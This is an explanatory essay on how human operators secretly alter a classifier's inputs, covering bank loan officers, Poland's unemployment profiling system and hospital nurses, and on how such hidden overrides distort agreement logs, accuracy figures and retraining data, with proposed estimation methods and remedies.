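This limits how much an organisation can deter hidden overrides by auditing more. Suppose auditors catch 80% of hidden overrides when the file contradicts the entry and none when it doesn't. If three-quarters of hidden overrides leave a contradiction, the auditors find 60% overall, as in the original calculation. Once operators learn to make the file match the entry, the share that leave a contradiction might fall to a tenth, and the auditors would find only 8%. Even if the bank then audited every exposed case, it would not reach the 9%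 chance of discovery it needs.

To find out whether this has happened, the bank can take a random sample of exposed cases and check them against evidence the officer didn't write, such as statements sent directly by the applicant's bank. Suppose a file audit finds hidden overrides in 1% of the sample and the outside check finds them in 6%. If the outside check catches every override, the file audit catches only one in six. The bank would then have to audit 54% of exposed cases by reading files, but only 9% by checking outside evidence. The outside check is therefore cheaper if each one costs less than six times as much as reading a file.

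## Correcting the oversight record

Few organisations check enough cases against outside evidence to know how often operators hide an override. Most judge human supervision from the log, by counting how often operators override the classifier, how often they agree with it and how often its outputs turn out to be right. Hidden overrides distort all three figures because the log records each one as agreement.

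### How 12% disagreement becomes 0.6%

In an invented example, a bank's loan officers review 10,000 applications in a year and disagree with the model about 1,200 of them. They openly override it in 60 cases, change the inputs in 700 and reluctantly accept the output in 440.

| What the officer thought and did | Cases | What goes in the log |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the output | 8,800 | Agreement |
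| Disagreed and overrode it openly | 60 | Override |
| Disagreed and changed the inputs | 700 | Agreement |
| Disagreed but accepted the output | 440 | Agreement |

The log shows 9,940 agreements and 60 departures, an agreement rate of 99.4%, but the officers actually agreed with the model only 88% of the time. They disagreed with it in 1,200 cases and departed from it in 760. The log therefore undercounts disagreements by a factor of 20 and departures by a factor of nearly 13.

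Managers who see 99.4% agreement may conclude that the reviewers add nothing and let the model decide alone. They would expect about 60 decisions in 10,000 to change. But if someone with no stake in the outcome then entered the inputs, 760 would change.

A rising agreement rate is also hard to interpret. If officers switch from open to hidden overrides in 30 cases next year, agreement rises from 99.4% to 99.7%, and the bank may think its model has improved.

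#### Accuracy

The bank measures the model's accuracy by comparing its outputs with what happened later. But in 700 cases the logged output is the one the officer wanted. Suppose the model would have been right 9,000 times with unaltered inputs and, unrealistically, that the bank eventually learns the right answer in every case. Each hidden override then either corrects a wrong output or makes a right one wrong.

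| Hidden overrides in which the officer was right | Model's accuracy with honest inputs | Accuracy the bank measures |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 90% | 92.8% |
| 50% | 90% | 90% |
| 30% | 90% | 87.2% |

In the top row, the bank credits the model with its officers' good judgment, so the model will do worse than the bank expects if it is used where nobody adjusts the inputs. In the bottom row, the bank blames the model for the officers' mistakes and may pay to replace a model that works. The middle figure is correct only because the errors cancel out. The bank can't tell from the log which row applies, because that depends on how often officers are right when they disagree with the model.

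#### Reasons and responsibility

Officers write down their reasons only when they override openly, so the bank has reasons for only 60 of the 1,200 disagreements. Those 60 are unlikely to be typical, because an officer who dislikes how the model treats living costs can change the figure entered for them, while one who distrusts the outside credit score can't edit it and has to override openly and give a reason.

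Perhaps 40 of the 60 forms are complaints about the credit score and 20 are about living costs, while 600 of the 700 hidden overrides involve living costs. A developer who reads the forms will work on the credit score first, although living costs account for 620 of the 760 departures.

The log also places responsibility on the wrong people. An officer who openly overrides the model on ten loans, two of which default, has to explain both defaults. A colleague with 100 hidden overrides, 20 of which end in default, seems to have followed the model every time, so the model's developers have to explain those defaults.

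Reluctant acceptance causes the opposite problem. If a rejected applicant complains, the bank can point to an officer who reviewed the refusal and agreed, even if the officer privately thought it was wrong. The European Data Protection Supervisor's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) warns against using a human reviewer to deflect accountability for a system's decisions. It also explains that reviewers may stay silent because they lack the authority or confidence to object, or because they fear the consequences if the system later proves right.

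### How Poland's job centres recorded 99.4% agreement

Between 2014 and 2019, Polish labour offices used a scoring system to sort unemployed people into three groups, called profiles. *Czy algorytmy wprowadzają w błąd?* (Sztandar-Sztanderska, Kotnarowski and Zieleńska, 2021) reconstructs how the system worked from internal ministry documents, some of which the Panoptykon Foundation, a digital-rights group, had obtained through a court case.

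The system took eight facts about the person, such as age and education, from the office's records. An employee, the client counsellor, then interviewed the person and ticked answers to 16 more questions. The software gave points for each answer and computed a profile.

| Profile | Whom it was for | Help available |
|---|---|---|
| I | People thought most able to find work | Mainly job placement, with other programmes in justified cases |
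| II | People in between | The widest range, including training and subsidised jobs |
| III | People thought least able to find work | Almost none of the regular programmes |

The profile mattered most to people in the third group. Poland's Supreme Audit Office concluded that the lack of support helped keep them unemployed. They had no right to contest the profile, but the counsellor could change it by entering a justification.

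In the first half-year, counsellors accepted 99.4% of the computed profiles. More than half of the counsellors (51.7%) never made a correction, and in 32% of offices nobody did.

Nearly a third of offices had no corrections, which suggests that local habits or instructions mattered. At the national correction rate of 0.58%, an office that profiled 1,000 people would have made about six corrections, with about a 0.3% chance of making none. One office was handling 60 to 70 people a day at the start, so it would have reached 1,000 in about three weeks. Chance can't plausibly explain so many offices without corrections, unless those offices profiled very few people.

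#### A low correction rate as proof

To show that the scores measured a person's "employment potential", the ministry's documents proposed relying on staff intuition and treating each correction as a sign that the tool had made a mistake. Since staff had corrected only 0.58% of profiles, the ministry concluded that the tool was working. One report noted that the profiles had not caused mass opposition among staff. A standard check would have compared the scores with something that ought to be related to them, such as how soon people found work.

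One would expect a correction rate of 0.58% from an accurate tool, but also from a poor tool that staff avoid correcting, so the figure is weak evidence for either. The ministry had good reason to suspect avoidance, because the report that gave the figure also acknowledged that staff were avoiding corrections.

Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, in *Changing social citizenship through information technology*, explain why. Writing a justification took time, and the ministry could see every changed profile and might ask about it. The software displayed a warning, highlighted in green, that it recorded all changes. The counsellor's choices during the interview left no such trace. In terms of the loan officer's payoff comparison, the ministry had attached effort and risk to open overrides and almost none to hidden ones.

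Many counsellors may not have had an opinion about the profile. In 2014 there were on average 234 unemployed people per counsellor. The average interview in December 2014 took 5.2 minutes, and in 2015 most took four minutes or less, which left about 15 seconds for each question. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska suspect that counsellors didn't ask some of the questions. In an agreement rate, a counsellor who had no time to think about the case counts the same as one who considered it carefully and agreed.

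The ministry tried to encourage corrections by adding a list of standard reasons, so that counsellors no longer had to think of their own. This probably saved time, but developers learn less from a reason picked from a list than from one written for the case.

The few corrections that staff were willing to make openly also influenced how the system classified other people, because the ministry used them as one argument for redrawing the boundaries between profiles. The ministry estimated that this change would affect hundreds of thousands of people, according to *Politics and algorithmic articulation of law* (Sztandar-Sztanderska and Mazur, 2025).

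#### What staff did when a profile seemed wrong

In 2019, Sztandar-Sztanderska, Kotnarowski and Zieleńska surveyed one randomly chosen member of the profiling staff at each of 190 labour offices. They asked how often the employee corrected a computed profile that seemed wrong.

| How often they corrected it | Share of staff |
|---|---|
| Never | 9% |
| Usually not | 24% |
| About half the time | 9% |
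| Usually | 40% |
| Always | 18% |

So even after five years, a third of the staff usually or always left a profile alone when they thought it was wrong.

These answers allow a rough estimate of how often staff disagreed with the tool. If "usually" means 75% of the time and "usually not" means 25%, the average employee corrected about 59% of the profiles that seemed wrong. Staff corrected fewer than 4% of all profiles, according to Sztandar-Sztanderska and Mazur. Dividing 4% by 0.59 gives about 7%, so staff would have disagreed with at most about one profile in 14.

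This estimate could easily be too low. Staff may have exaggerated how often they made corrections, and the calculation weights them equally regardless of how many people they profiled. It also misses any profile that a counsellor had already steered during the interview, because the result would then have seemed right.

The survey shows how much room counsellors had to steer. In at least half of their interviews, 82% of counsellors reworded questions, 62% changed their order, and 61% heard answers that weren't on the list.

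Rewording a question isn't proof of manipulation, though. Two-thirds of the staff said unemployed people had difficulty with some of the questions, and every counsellor surveyed had helped people understand them. One question asked what the person was able to do to improve their chances of getting a job. The expected answers included moving house, working abroad and working without a contract, but the ministry told counsellors not to show people the list. A counsellor who read the question aloud and waited would often have got a poor answer. A counsellor who explained it with examples might have affected the score without intending to change the profile, depending on which examples they chose.

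Sometimes the form offered no truthful answer. It asked what made it hard for the person to find work, but the list of answers didn't include homelessness or a criminal record. For a homeless person, some counsellors ticked "too much competition" or "health restrictions", and others looked for a related problem on the list. One approach was to make sure the person ended up in profile III whatever the computed score. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska don't say whether counsellors did this by openly correcting the profile or by choosing other answers.

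#### Evidence that staff adjusted the answers

Several accounts report that staff influenced the profile, but some describe a hidden override more clearly than others. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Mazur are the most explicit, writing that caseworkers sometimes used the data they entered to influence the computed result. In *When a Human Says “No” to a Computer*, Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska (2022) refer to "invisible discretionary practices" by which staff worked around the system without openly correcting it. They found that staff were critical of the algorithm but reluctant to overrule it.

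Niklas's *Profiling the unemployed* summarises a report for Panoptykon. Many clerks treated the computer as the decision-maker, while others used the profile as one part of a broader assessment. Another strategy was "adjusting the profile to the expectations of the unemployed person". GISWatch's *Algorithms deciding the future of social rights* (2019) repeats this and cites a 2019 bill to amend Poland's employment law.

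Neither Niklas nor GISWatch explains whether clerks adjusted the profile through the official correction or through the answers. Corrections were very rare, so if many clerks did this, they more likely did it through the answers. But few clerks may have done it. The original report focused on transparency and discrimination, according to Panoptykon (2016), so it wasn't designed to count manipulated entries. None of these sources gives a number, and the 700 hidden overrides in the bank example are not an estimate for Poland.

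Counsellors had reasons to push profiles in both directions. A client in profile III could get almost no help, so a sympathetic counsellor would want to keep clients out of it. But one counsellor told Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska that having people in profile III was a big plus, because "I don't have to take care of them", which left more time for the others.

The overall shares of the three profiles don't show how common either kind of steering was. The ministry had set the boundaries so that 15% of people would fall into profile I, 70% into II and 15% into III. At the end of each year from 2015 to 2019, the actual shares were about 2%, 63 to 68%, and 29 to 35%. Counsellors may have started entering different answers, but the figures also leave out anyone no longer registered on December 31. Because people leave the register when they find work, and some find it quickly, profile I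 would look small and profile III large even if every entry were honest.

In an official evaluation, 44% of staff said the tool was useless in their everyday work, GISWatch reports. In 2018, Poland's Constitutional Tribunal ruled that the law behind the system was unconstitutional, and the government stopped using the system the following year. The ruling concerned how the law had authorised the use of personal data, not whether the profiles were accurate or the staff's agreement had been genuine.

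A better tool alone would not have made the agreement rate informative either. Sztandar-Sztanderska (2025) argues in *How Context Matters* that policy, the organisation, professionalism and technology all affect whether frontline staff can oversee such a system. Two offices with the same classifier and the same error rate could therefore have quite different override rates.

### Estimating true disagreement

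An organisation can estimate what its log leaves out by collecting other evidence. In the bank example, suppose officers made 450 of the 700 hidden overrides by changing the inputs after seeing an unwelcome output, and the other 250 by adjusting the inputs before the first scoring trial.

| Repair | What it estimates | Result in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Keep every scoring trial | Cases in which re-entry changed the output | 450 |
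| Ask for the operator's view before showing the output | Disagreements with the first output | 950 |
| Have someone else re-enter a random sample | All cases in which the operator's inputs changed the output | 700 |
| Survey staff anonymously | How many operators do it, and why | No count of cases |

#### Keep every trial

The log should store the inputs, the output, the time and the user for every trial, which the European bank's official systems didn't do. The bank can then count the applications whose output changed between the first trial and the last. This count includes honest corrections but misses the 250 cases in which the officer adjusted the figures before the first trial.

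#### Ask before showing the output

In a random sample of cases, the officer enters the inputs and records whether to approve the loan before seeing the model's output. The software locks both entries. Comparing the officer's judgment with the output reveals the 60 open overrides, the 440 reluctant acceptances and the 450 cases in which the officer would otherwise have re-entered the figures, which together make up 950, or 9.5%, of applications. A sample of 500 applications would give an estimate of about 7 to 12%.

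The order matters because people's views change once they see an output. The EDPS paper describes a study in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from an AI system. Their accuracy fell significantly when the suggestions were wrong. If the bank asked officers for their opinion after showing them the score, some would adopt the model's answer, and the bank would underestimate how often officers disagree with the model.

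The form should also allow "no opinion". In Poland, this option could have separated counsellors who agreed with a profile from those who had only four minutes with the person. Managers shouldn't use the answers to assess individual officers, because officers would then learn to predict the model's output and write that down.

#### Re-enter a random sample

A second person with no stake in the output enters the same cases from the original evidence, without seeing the officer's figures, and the software scores them again. Honest people also differ, so the bank needs a baseline for how often two people with no stake get different outputs. If the second person's entries change the output in 10% of cases and the baseline is 3%, honest disagreement doesn't account for the other 7% or so, which corresponds to the 700 hidden overrides. With 1,000 cases in the sample, the estimate could be off by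 about two percentage points either way, or slightly more because the baseline is also uncertain. As with officers' corrections, the bank should also check whether nearly all the differences favour approval.

Re-entering inputs is harder when they come from an interview. A Polish labour office would have needed a recording of the interview, or a second counsellor to interview the same person, who might have given different answers.

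#### Survey the staff

A survey can collect information that logs don't record, such as why an operator accepted an output that seemed wrong. It estimates how many operators have done something, not how many cases they did it in. The 2019 survey in Poland asked about open corrections and how staff conducted interviews. The most useful question for finding hidden overrides would be how often staff chose answers to reach a particular profile, but the published results don't include this.

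Operators may not believe that a survey is anonymous. One solution is to build chance into the answers. When asked whether they have hidden an override, each operator privately tosses a coin, answers "yes" if it lands heads, and answers truthfully if it lands tails. A "yes" therefore doesn't prove that an operator hid an override. If 60% say yes, about 50 percentage points come from the coin. The other 10 come from the half who answered truthfully, so about 20% of operators have hidden an override.

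The protection makes the estimate much less precise. With 190 respondents, the true share could be from about 6 to 34%, whereas honest answers to direct questions would narrow the range to about 14 to 26%. The coin is worth using only if many operators would otherwise lie.

#### Put the estimates together

The bank can combine these results to work out how often officers disagreed with the classifier and how they responded. Re-entry by a second person finds 700 hidden overrides and the trial log finds 450 of them, so officers must have adjusted the other 250 before the first trial. Adding those 250 to the 950 disagreements with the first output gives 1,200 disagreements in total. Subtracting the 60 open and 700 hidden overrides leaves 440 reluctant acceptances.

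Real estimates won't fit together so neatly, so the bank should report them as ranges. If hidden overrides make up 5 to 9% of cases and open ones 0.6%, officers depart from the model in 5.6 to 9.6% of cases. This range is less precise than the 0.6% in the log but much more accurate.

### What EU law requires

Green (2022), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, calls human oversight a centrepiece of efforts to regulate how governments use algorithms. The EU's AI Act applies its main oversight duties to "high-risk" systems, which include those that assess people's creditworthiness or their eligibility for public benefits. Three of the Act's articles are relevant to hidden overrides.

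| Article | What it requires | Would it reveal a hidden override? |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | The system must be able to record events automatically | Only if the log keeps inputs that the operator later replaced |
| 14 | The people overseeing the system must be able to understand, disregard and reverse its output | No, but it gives operators an open alternative |
| 26 | The organisation using the system must appoint competent overseers, monitor the system, keep its logs and look after the input data it controls | Only if someone compares the entries with other evidence |

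Article 12 requires logs that help identify risks and monitor how the system operates, but it doesn't explicitly require a lender or welfare office to keep every scoring trial. A log with only the final inputs and output might therefore be acceptable, although it arguably records too little to monitor the system properly.

The article is more specific about systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features. Their logs must include the time of each use, the database searched and the input data for any search that led to a match. In a case like that of the New York detectives who replaced a suspect's photo with one of Woody Harrelson, the log would have to show that a first search took place, but it would not have to include the suspect's photo, which produced no match.

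Article 14 of the EU AI Act protects the ability to override a system but doesn't require anyone to measure how often operators actually disagree with it. Poland's counsellors formally had that ability. Article 26 also requires overseers to have the necessary training, authority and support, which could help if managers discourage overrides. Levitina (2024), in *Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act*, argues that EU law still doesn't adequately address the quality of human oversight.

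The input data duty in Article 26 seems the most promising, but it requires the data to be "relevant and sufficiently representative" for the system's purpose. An understated living cost is still relevant, and one false entry hardly affects whether the data are representative. The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, fits false entries better because it requires personal data to be accurate. Neither rule clearly covers an officer who picks the most convenient of several defensible figures.

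Article 26 also sets a short minimum period for keeping logs, generally six months, although banks must follow the record-keeping rules for financial services. Berg and colleagues counted loan defaults over 12 months, so an organisation that deleted its trials after six could not have repeated their test. Organisations should keep the trials until they know how the cases turned out, as far as data protection law allows.

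High agreement can also mislead a regulator about who made the decision. The EDPS paper suggests that an organisation should treat a system as if it were operating on its own if operators rely heavily on its recommendations. That is sensible when operators accept recommendations reluctantly or when counsellors have no time to think. But if operators have been changing the inputs, an agreement rate of 99.4% can make decisions look automatic when people made many of them.

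The AI Act came into force on August 1, 2024, as Computer Weekly notes, but its duties start to apply at different times. In 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the duties for high-risk systems, so an organisation should take its deadline from the current consolidated text, not the 2024 version. It should also check whether the Act covers its classifier. The Act isn't meant to cover software that only carries out rules written by people, which could exclude a simple points system like Poland's, even though its operators can hide overrides just as easily.

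## Checking and repairing the training data

A bank that keeps its scoring records to judge human oversight will probably also use them to retrain its model. If it keeps only the final inputs, it will train the new model on the figures that officers altered. The damage depends on the *label*, the answer that developers train the model to predict.

### When the label is a later outcome

A lender can train a classifier on whether borrowers defaulted, and a hospital can train one on whether patients came back within 30 days. Operators can't edit these labels, but when they edit the inputs, the training data pairs accurate outcomes with false information about the borrower or patient.

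At the European bank whose officers retyped figures to reach the cut-off, loans with the cut-off rating of 11 defaulted in 7.83% of cases after one or two trials and in 10.11% after more. Berg and colleagues don't report how many loans were in each group, so suppose 30% had more than two trials. The final record doesn't distinguish between the groups, so a retrained model would assign all these borrowers the average:

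0.7 × 7.83% + 0.3 × 10.11% = 8.5%

The median application was for 10,000 euros. If a default costs the bank half of that, the expected loss on a borrower with honest entries is about 392 euros, but the model would estimate it at 426. A bank that charges for risk would pass the extra 34 euros on to that borrower.

Some honest applicants could lose the loan. If the bank refuses any group with an expected default rate above 8%, it now rejects everyone in this group, although it would have accepted the honest applicants on their own. Officers would then have a reason to aim for a rating of 10, and the next retraining could make that group look too risky as well.

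The 8.5% average depends on the assumed share of loans in the second group. It would be 8.1% if the share were 10%, and 9.0% if it were 50%. Some loans with only one or two trials probably also contained shaded figures. If so, the default rate for honestly reported loans is below 7.83%.

Training on altered inputs also changes how much weight the model gives each fact. Suppose 1,000 borrowers with low debts default 4% of the time and 1,000 with high debts default 12% of the time. Officers record 250 randomly chosen high-debt borrowers as having low debts. The recorded low-debt group now has 70 defaults among 1,250 borrowers, or 5.6%. The gap between the two groups' default rates shrinks from 8 percentage points to 6.4, so the retrained model gives debt too little weight.

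### When the label is the final decision

Some organisations have no clear outcome to train on, or would have to wait years for one, so they train the model to reproduce the decisions their staff approved. Hidden overrides are especially harmful here because they remove the disagreements the model could learn from.

Take the loan applicant with living costs of 1,400 euros whose score of 58 was just short of the cut-off.

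| What the officer does | Living costs in the record | Decision in the record | What it adds to retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overrides openly | 1,400 | Approve | A case the old model got wrong, in the officer's view |
| Overrides covertly | 1,150 | Approve | Nothing, because the old model already approves these inputs |
| Reluctantly accepts the refusal | 1,400 | Reject | Nothing, because the old model already rejects these inputs |

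In the hypothetical bank, officers recorded only 60 of their 1,200 disagreements with the old model. An unchanged copy of that model would therefore match 99.4% of the labels, and developers would have little reason to change anything. If officers had recorded every disagreement, the copy would have matched only 88%.

Giving the 60 open overrides extra weight wouldn't solve this, because most of them concerned credit scores, while most of the hidden ones concerned living costs.

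### When only accepted cases have a label

A lender never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid. The European bank approved about 70% of applications, and 48% became loans after some customers turned down the offer. The model can learn from repayment outcomes only for that 48%.

Hidden overrides produce some of this missing evidence but record it under the wrong rating. Suppose an applicant with an honest rating of 12 should be refused, but an officer changes the debts entered to get an 11, and the bank makes the loan. The bank no longer knowingly lends to 12s, so it could learn about them from whether this borrower repays. But the record lists the borrower as an 11, so the outcome distorts the bank's data on 11s and adds nothing to its data on 12s.

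If the bank has kept every trial, it can move each of these loans back to its first rating. It still can't treat them as typical loans rated 12, because an officer chose to help these applicants and not others. They may be safer than average if the officer knew the applicants well, or riskier if the officer picked whoever wanted the largest loan.

Older loans are a poor substitute. In 2008, when the bank still accepted ratings down to 14, loans rated 12 defaulted about 5.2% of the time after one or two trials. But the default rate for comparable loans rated 11 rose from 4.7% to 7.8% between the two periods, so the 2008 figure would probably understate the risk of loans rated 12 today.

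### When the operator was right

Even an operator with excellent judgment can teach the model something false. Suppose a hospital uses a model to predict which patients will be readmitted within 30 days, and sends a nurse to visit the high-risk ones at home. The form asks whether the patient lives alone, but has no field for confusion about medicines. The ward nurses know such confusion is a bad sign, so they record confused patients as living alone to get them a visit.

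| Patients | Number | Readmitted |
|---|---|---|
| Live alone | 200 | 15% |
| Live with someone and are confused about their medicines | 100 | 30% |
| Live with someone and aren't confused | 700 | 10% |

Accurate records show that 15% of patients who live alone return, compared with 12.5% of the others. After the nurses' changes, the recorded rates are 20% and 10%. The nurses were right about all 100 confused patients, but the retrained model adds 10 percentage points of risk for living alone instead of 2.5.

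The new model may still predict better on this ward, because "lives alone" has partly become a code for "the nurse is worried". Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2020) point out in *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* that manipulation can improve predictions when it signals something relevant that the data leave out. The improvement lasts only while the nurses keep using the code. At another hospital, where the entries are honest, the new model would predict a 10% risk for a confused patient who lives with family. The true risk is 30%, and a model trained on honest data would have predicted 12.5%. Adding a field for confusion would keep the nurses' knowledge in the data without the false relation.

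### When the model changes its own data

The example assumes that home visits don't affect readmissions. If the visits prevent half of them, the recorded readmission rate for patients who "live alone" falls from 20% to 10%, the same as for everyone else. A model retrained on these records would predict no extra risk for these patients and stop recommending the visits that had reduced it.

Computer scientists call this *performative prediction*: using a model changes the data it is later judged on and learns from. If *θ* stands for the model's settings and *D*(*θ*) for the cases that arise while it is in use, the model's real error is

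*R*(*θ*) = average of loss(*z*, *θ*), with cases *z* drawn from *D*(*θ*)

Ordinary retraining chooses the model that would have worked best on the cases collected under the old one. It doesn't account for how the new model will change the cases again. A model is *stable* if retraining on the data it produces gives the same model. A stable model isn't necessarily the best available, because another might lead people to behave in ways that are easier to predict.

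*Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2025) simulates how badly retraining can go. In the simulation, people alter three inputs to get a better result, and some find this much easier than others.

| Decision rule | Squared error on its training data | Squared error in use |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.25 | 4,198 |
| Retrained once | 1.90 | 1,491 |
| Retrained twice | 0.25 | 4,215 |
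| Retrained 1,000 times | 0.32 | 8,401 |
| Designed to anticipate the alterations | 7.27 | 6.86 |

Each retraining moved the weight to different inputs, people altered those instead, and the next retraining moved the weight back. The researchers chose the settings to show a large effect, so the numbers don't predict how large it would be at a real bank. In a milder simulation based on data from Kenyan phone users, retraining performed almost as well as the anticipating rule after about four rounds, then got worse. The decline was small when the rule predicted income, but when it predicted intelligence, it ended up performing worse than it had at the start.

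In the first simulation, every retrained rule fitted its training data well. Developers often test a model on records held back from training, but this wouldn't have detected the problem either, because those records contain the same alterations. They need to test the new model on cases that arose after it went into use.

### Mortgage models that failed when lenders changed

US mortgage lending before the 2008 financial crisis shows how inaccurate a model's predictions can become when the people supplying the cases change their behaviour. Lenders increasingly sold their loans to investors, who saw a borrower's credit score and a few other recorded facts. A lender that planned to sell a loan had much less reason to find out whether the borrower's job was secure than one that planned to keep it, because investors wouldn't pay for information they couldn't verify.

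According to Rajan, Seru and Vig (2015), in *The failure of models that predict failure*, lenders came to set interest rates using only the facts they reported to investors. As a result, among borrowers who looked the same on paper, those who got loans became riskier. In their 2009 working paper, credit scores and the size of the loan relative to the home's value explained 3% of the variation in interest rates in 1997 and almost 50% in 2006.

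Rajan and colleagues fitted a default model to subprime mortgages (loans to borrowers with weak credit) issued from 1997 to 2000, then applied it to later loans. For loans from 2004, the model predicted that about 6.1% would default within two years, but 13.9% did. They also refitted the model on all the earlier years, and then added later changes in house prices.

| Loans issued in | Shortfall of the original model | Shortfall after refitting | Shortfall after refitting and adding house prices |
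|---|---|---|---|
| 2005 | 14.7 points | 8.3 points | 4.9 points |
| 2006 | 25.5 points | 15.1 points | 6.1 points |

Refitting helped but didn't fully correct the predictions, partly because the data still included many loans from before lenders changed their behavior. Rajan and colleagues warn that using a longer history can make this worse by mixing periods in which the same facts meant different things. A real lender would have done worse than the results in the table, because in 2006 it couldn't yet know how many of the 2005 loans would default within two years, let alone how house prices would change.

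Falling house prices explain much of why the model predicted too few defaults for loans from 2005 and 2006, but not why it did the same for loans from 2001 to 2004. The model's errors were close to zero for poorly documented loans issued in 1999 and 2000, before lending had changed much. This makes it more plausible that lenders changed their behaviour than that the model never worked.

This case did not involve hidden overrides, and the researchers found no support for the idea that borrowers had inflated their credit scores. Even if an auditor had verified every score, the model would still have failed, because lenders had stopped screening for things the scores didn't measure. Loan officers who edit inputs would add a second error to this one.

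### Repairing the data and the model

None of these studies provides direct evidence on how to repair a deployed classifier. Berg and colleagues observed altered entries but didn't retrain the bank's model. Rajan and colleagues refitted models, but the inputs may have been accurate. Björkegren and colleagues tested a repair on people who altered their own behaviour, not on staff who altered other people's records. A bank with a complete trial log could run a more direct test on past data. It could train one model on first entries and another on final entries, then compare their predictions for loans whose inputs had been audited.

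#### Train on first entries

The simplest repair is to train on what the officer entered before seeing an output. At the European bank, the first rating helped predict default but the later change didn't, so the first entries seem to have contained most of the useful information.

If the bank used only officers' first entries, it would lose some genuine corrections, such as adding a missing zero to someone's income. It could keep a later entry if a document supports it and use the first one otherwise. Officers will start shaping their first entries if they learn that the bank relies on those entries.

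A model trained on first entries can still underestimate risk when it scores final ones. If it correctly learns that honest 11s default 7.83% of the time, it will apply that rate to retyped 11s too. If 30% of the 11s are retyped, the bank expects 7.83% of these loans to default, but 8.5% do. The edits no longer raise honest borrowers' predicted risk, but the bank bears the extra losses. To avoid this, the bank has to use first entries for scoring as well as training, or require evidence for any later change that improves the score.

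#### Give less weight to inputs that are easy to alter

Frankel and Kartik (2019), in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, show why a designer should give an alterable input even less weight than retraining suggests. In their model, the recorded figure is

recorded figure = honest figure + *m* × weight × ability to alter it

The more the decision depends on the figure, the more people alter it. *m* measures how easy the figure is to alter in general. The figure loses information because some people alter it more than others, so a high figure could reflect either a good applicant or a skilled manipulator. If everyone altered it by the same amount, the designer could subtract that amount.

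Frankel and Kartik illustrate this with an example in which the weight on the input is 1 before anyone alters the data, 0.7 once repeated retraining settles, and about 0.6 under the best rule. The table uses the simplest version of their model, in which the honest figure and the ability to alter it are unrelated, and alteration is just easy enough for retraining to settle at 0.7. A designer who ignored the input would get an error of 1.

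| How the designer chooses the weight | Weight | Weight that new data would suggest | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses data from before anyone altered it | 1 | 0.53 | 0.87 |
| Retrains until the weight stops changing | 0.7 | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| Commits to a lower weight | 0.6 | 0.76 | 0.27 |

A weight of 0.7 fits the data as well as possible, so reducing it slightly barely lowers accuracy. The reduction also weakens operators' incentive to change the inputs, which makes the data more informative. In this example, retraining achieves most of the improvement and the commitment adds a little more.

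Keeping the lower weight is difficult. An analyst who examines the new data will find that 0.76 fits better and recommend raising the weight. If the bank agrees, officers will alter the inputs more, and retraining will lead back to 0.7. A bank that keeps the lower weight may also lose business to competitors that use the data fully, and applicants whose living costs really are low will benefit less from them.

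A cut-off complicates this for loan officers, who gain from getting a case across it rather than from each extra point. Suppose lowering living costs by 250 euros used to add three points. If the bank halves the weight, the officer has to lower them by 500 euros to add the same three points, which is harder to defend. Fewer officers will probably try, but those who do will put larger errors into the training data.

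#### Measure how easily each input moves

Björkegren and colleagues ran an experiment with 1,557 smartphone users in Kenya to measure which inputs are easy to alter. Their app recorded how people used their phones, as some lenders' apps do to calculate credit scores. In some weeks, the app paid people the same whatever they did, which showed their normal behaviour. In others, it offered a randomly chosen reward for one action, such as 12 shillings for every incoming call.

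The researchers assumed that each additional change in behaviour is harder than the last, which gives

behaviour under the rule = normal behaviour + reward per action / cost of altering it

They estimated that a reward of one US cent per action would lead a typical person to send about 29 more texts a week but make only about two more calls. They then searched for the rule that would predict best after people had responded to it. The standard rule for guessing income deducted 0.395 cents for each text sent, while the new rule deducted only 0.107 cents but kept most of the weight on outgoing calls.

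Finally, the app offered people up to 1,000 shillings, about $10, if it predicted that they had a particular characteristic, such as a high income. Some people also saw the formula. The errors below are the typical difference between what the app paid people and what it should have paid, across all the characteristics tested.

| Rule | Error if nobody alters anything | Error when people knew the formula |
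|---|---|---|
| Standard | $3.66 | $4.64 |
| Designed to anticipate alterations | $3.74 | $4.13 |

The new rule would cost 8 cents in accuracy if everyone behaved normally, but it saved 51 cents when people knew the formula. Compared with keeping the standard rule secret, publishing it increased error by 23%, while switching to the new rule and publishing that increased error by about 9%. For income alone, the difference between the two rules could easily have been due to chance. Phone use was also a weak predictor of income, explaining less than 3% of the variation.

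A bank can't assume that its officers would respond like these phone users. Sending 29 texts takes some effort, but an officer can change any editable field in seconds and is held back mainly by the risk of discovery and the need for a defensible figure. The bank would have to measure how its own staff respond, and randomly varying the rule to do so would affect real applicants.

Two cheaper methods give rougher estimates. The bank can use its trial log to see which fields change most when an application fails, or it can ask people to predict how easily applicants would change each field. In a survey of 171 people, including researchers and staff of the centre that ran the experiment, predictions of how easily Kenyans would alter their phone use had a correlation of only 0.30 with the experiment's measurements. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2026) report in the online appendix to *Manipulation-Robust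 Prediction* that these predictions were still useful for one of two outcomes. In simulations where people knew the formula, the error in predicting income was $3.88 with the standard rule, $3.64 with a rule based on the survey and $3.59 with one based on the experiment. For intelligence, the choice of rule made almost no difference.

Most organisations also start with data that people have already altered. The appendix describes how to use such data to estimate normal behaviour and the cost of altering it at the same time. This still requires random variation in the rule, and the result depends more on the model's assumptions.

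#### Drop the input

Medicare took a blunter approach and dropped some heavily coded diagnoses from its new risk model for private plans. MedPAC estimates that the new model roughly halved the coding gap. It also gives diabetes the same weight with or without complications, so plans no longer gain by recording a more severe form.

That is a large improvement for a change that requires no audits, but dropping a diagnosis also affects patients who really have it. Plans receive nothing extra for these patients, however much their care costs, so plans have less reason to want them as members. Plans can also search harder for the diagnoses that still raise their payments.

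In simulations with the Kenyan data, Björkegren and colleagues found that excluding the most easily altered inputs made the rules harder to manipulate but sometimes less accurate. Average battery level, for example, was one of the best predictors and also one of the easiest to change. They found that reducing an input's weight worked better than removing it.

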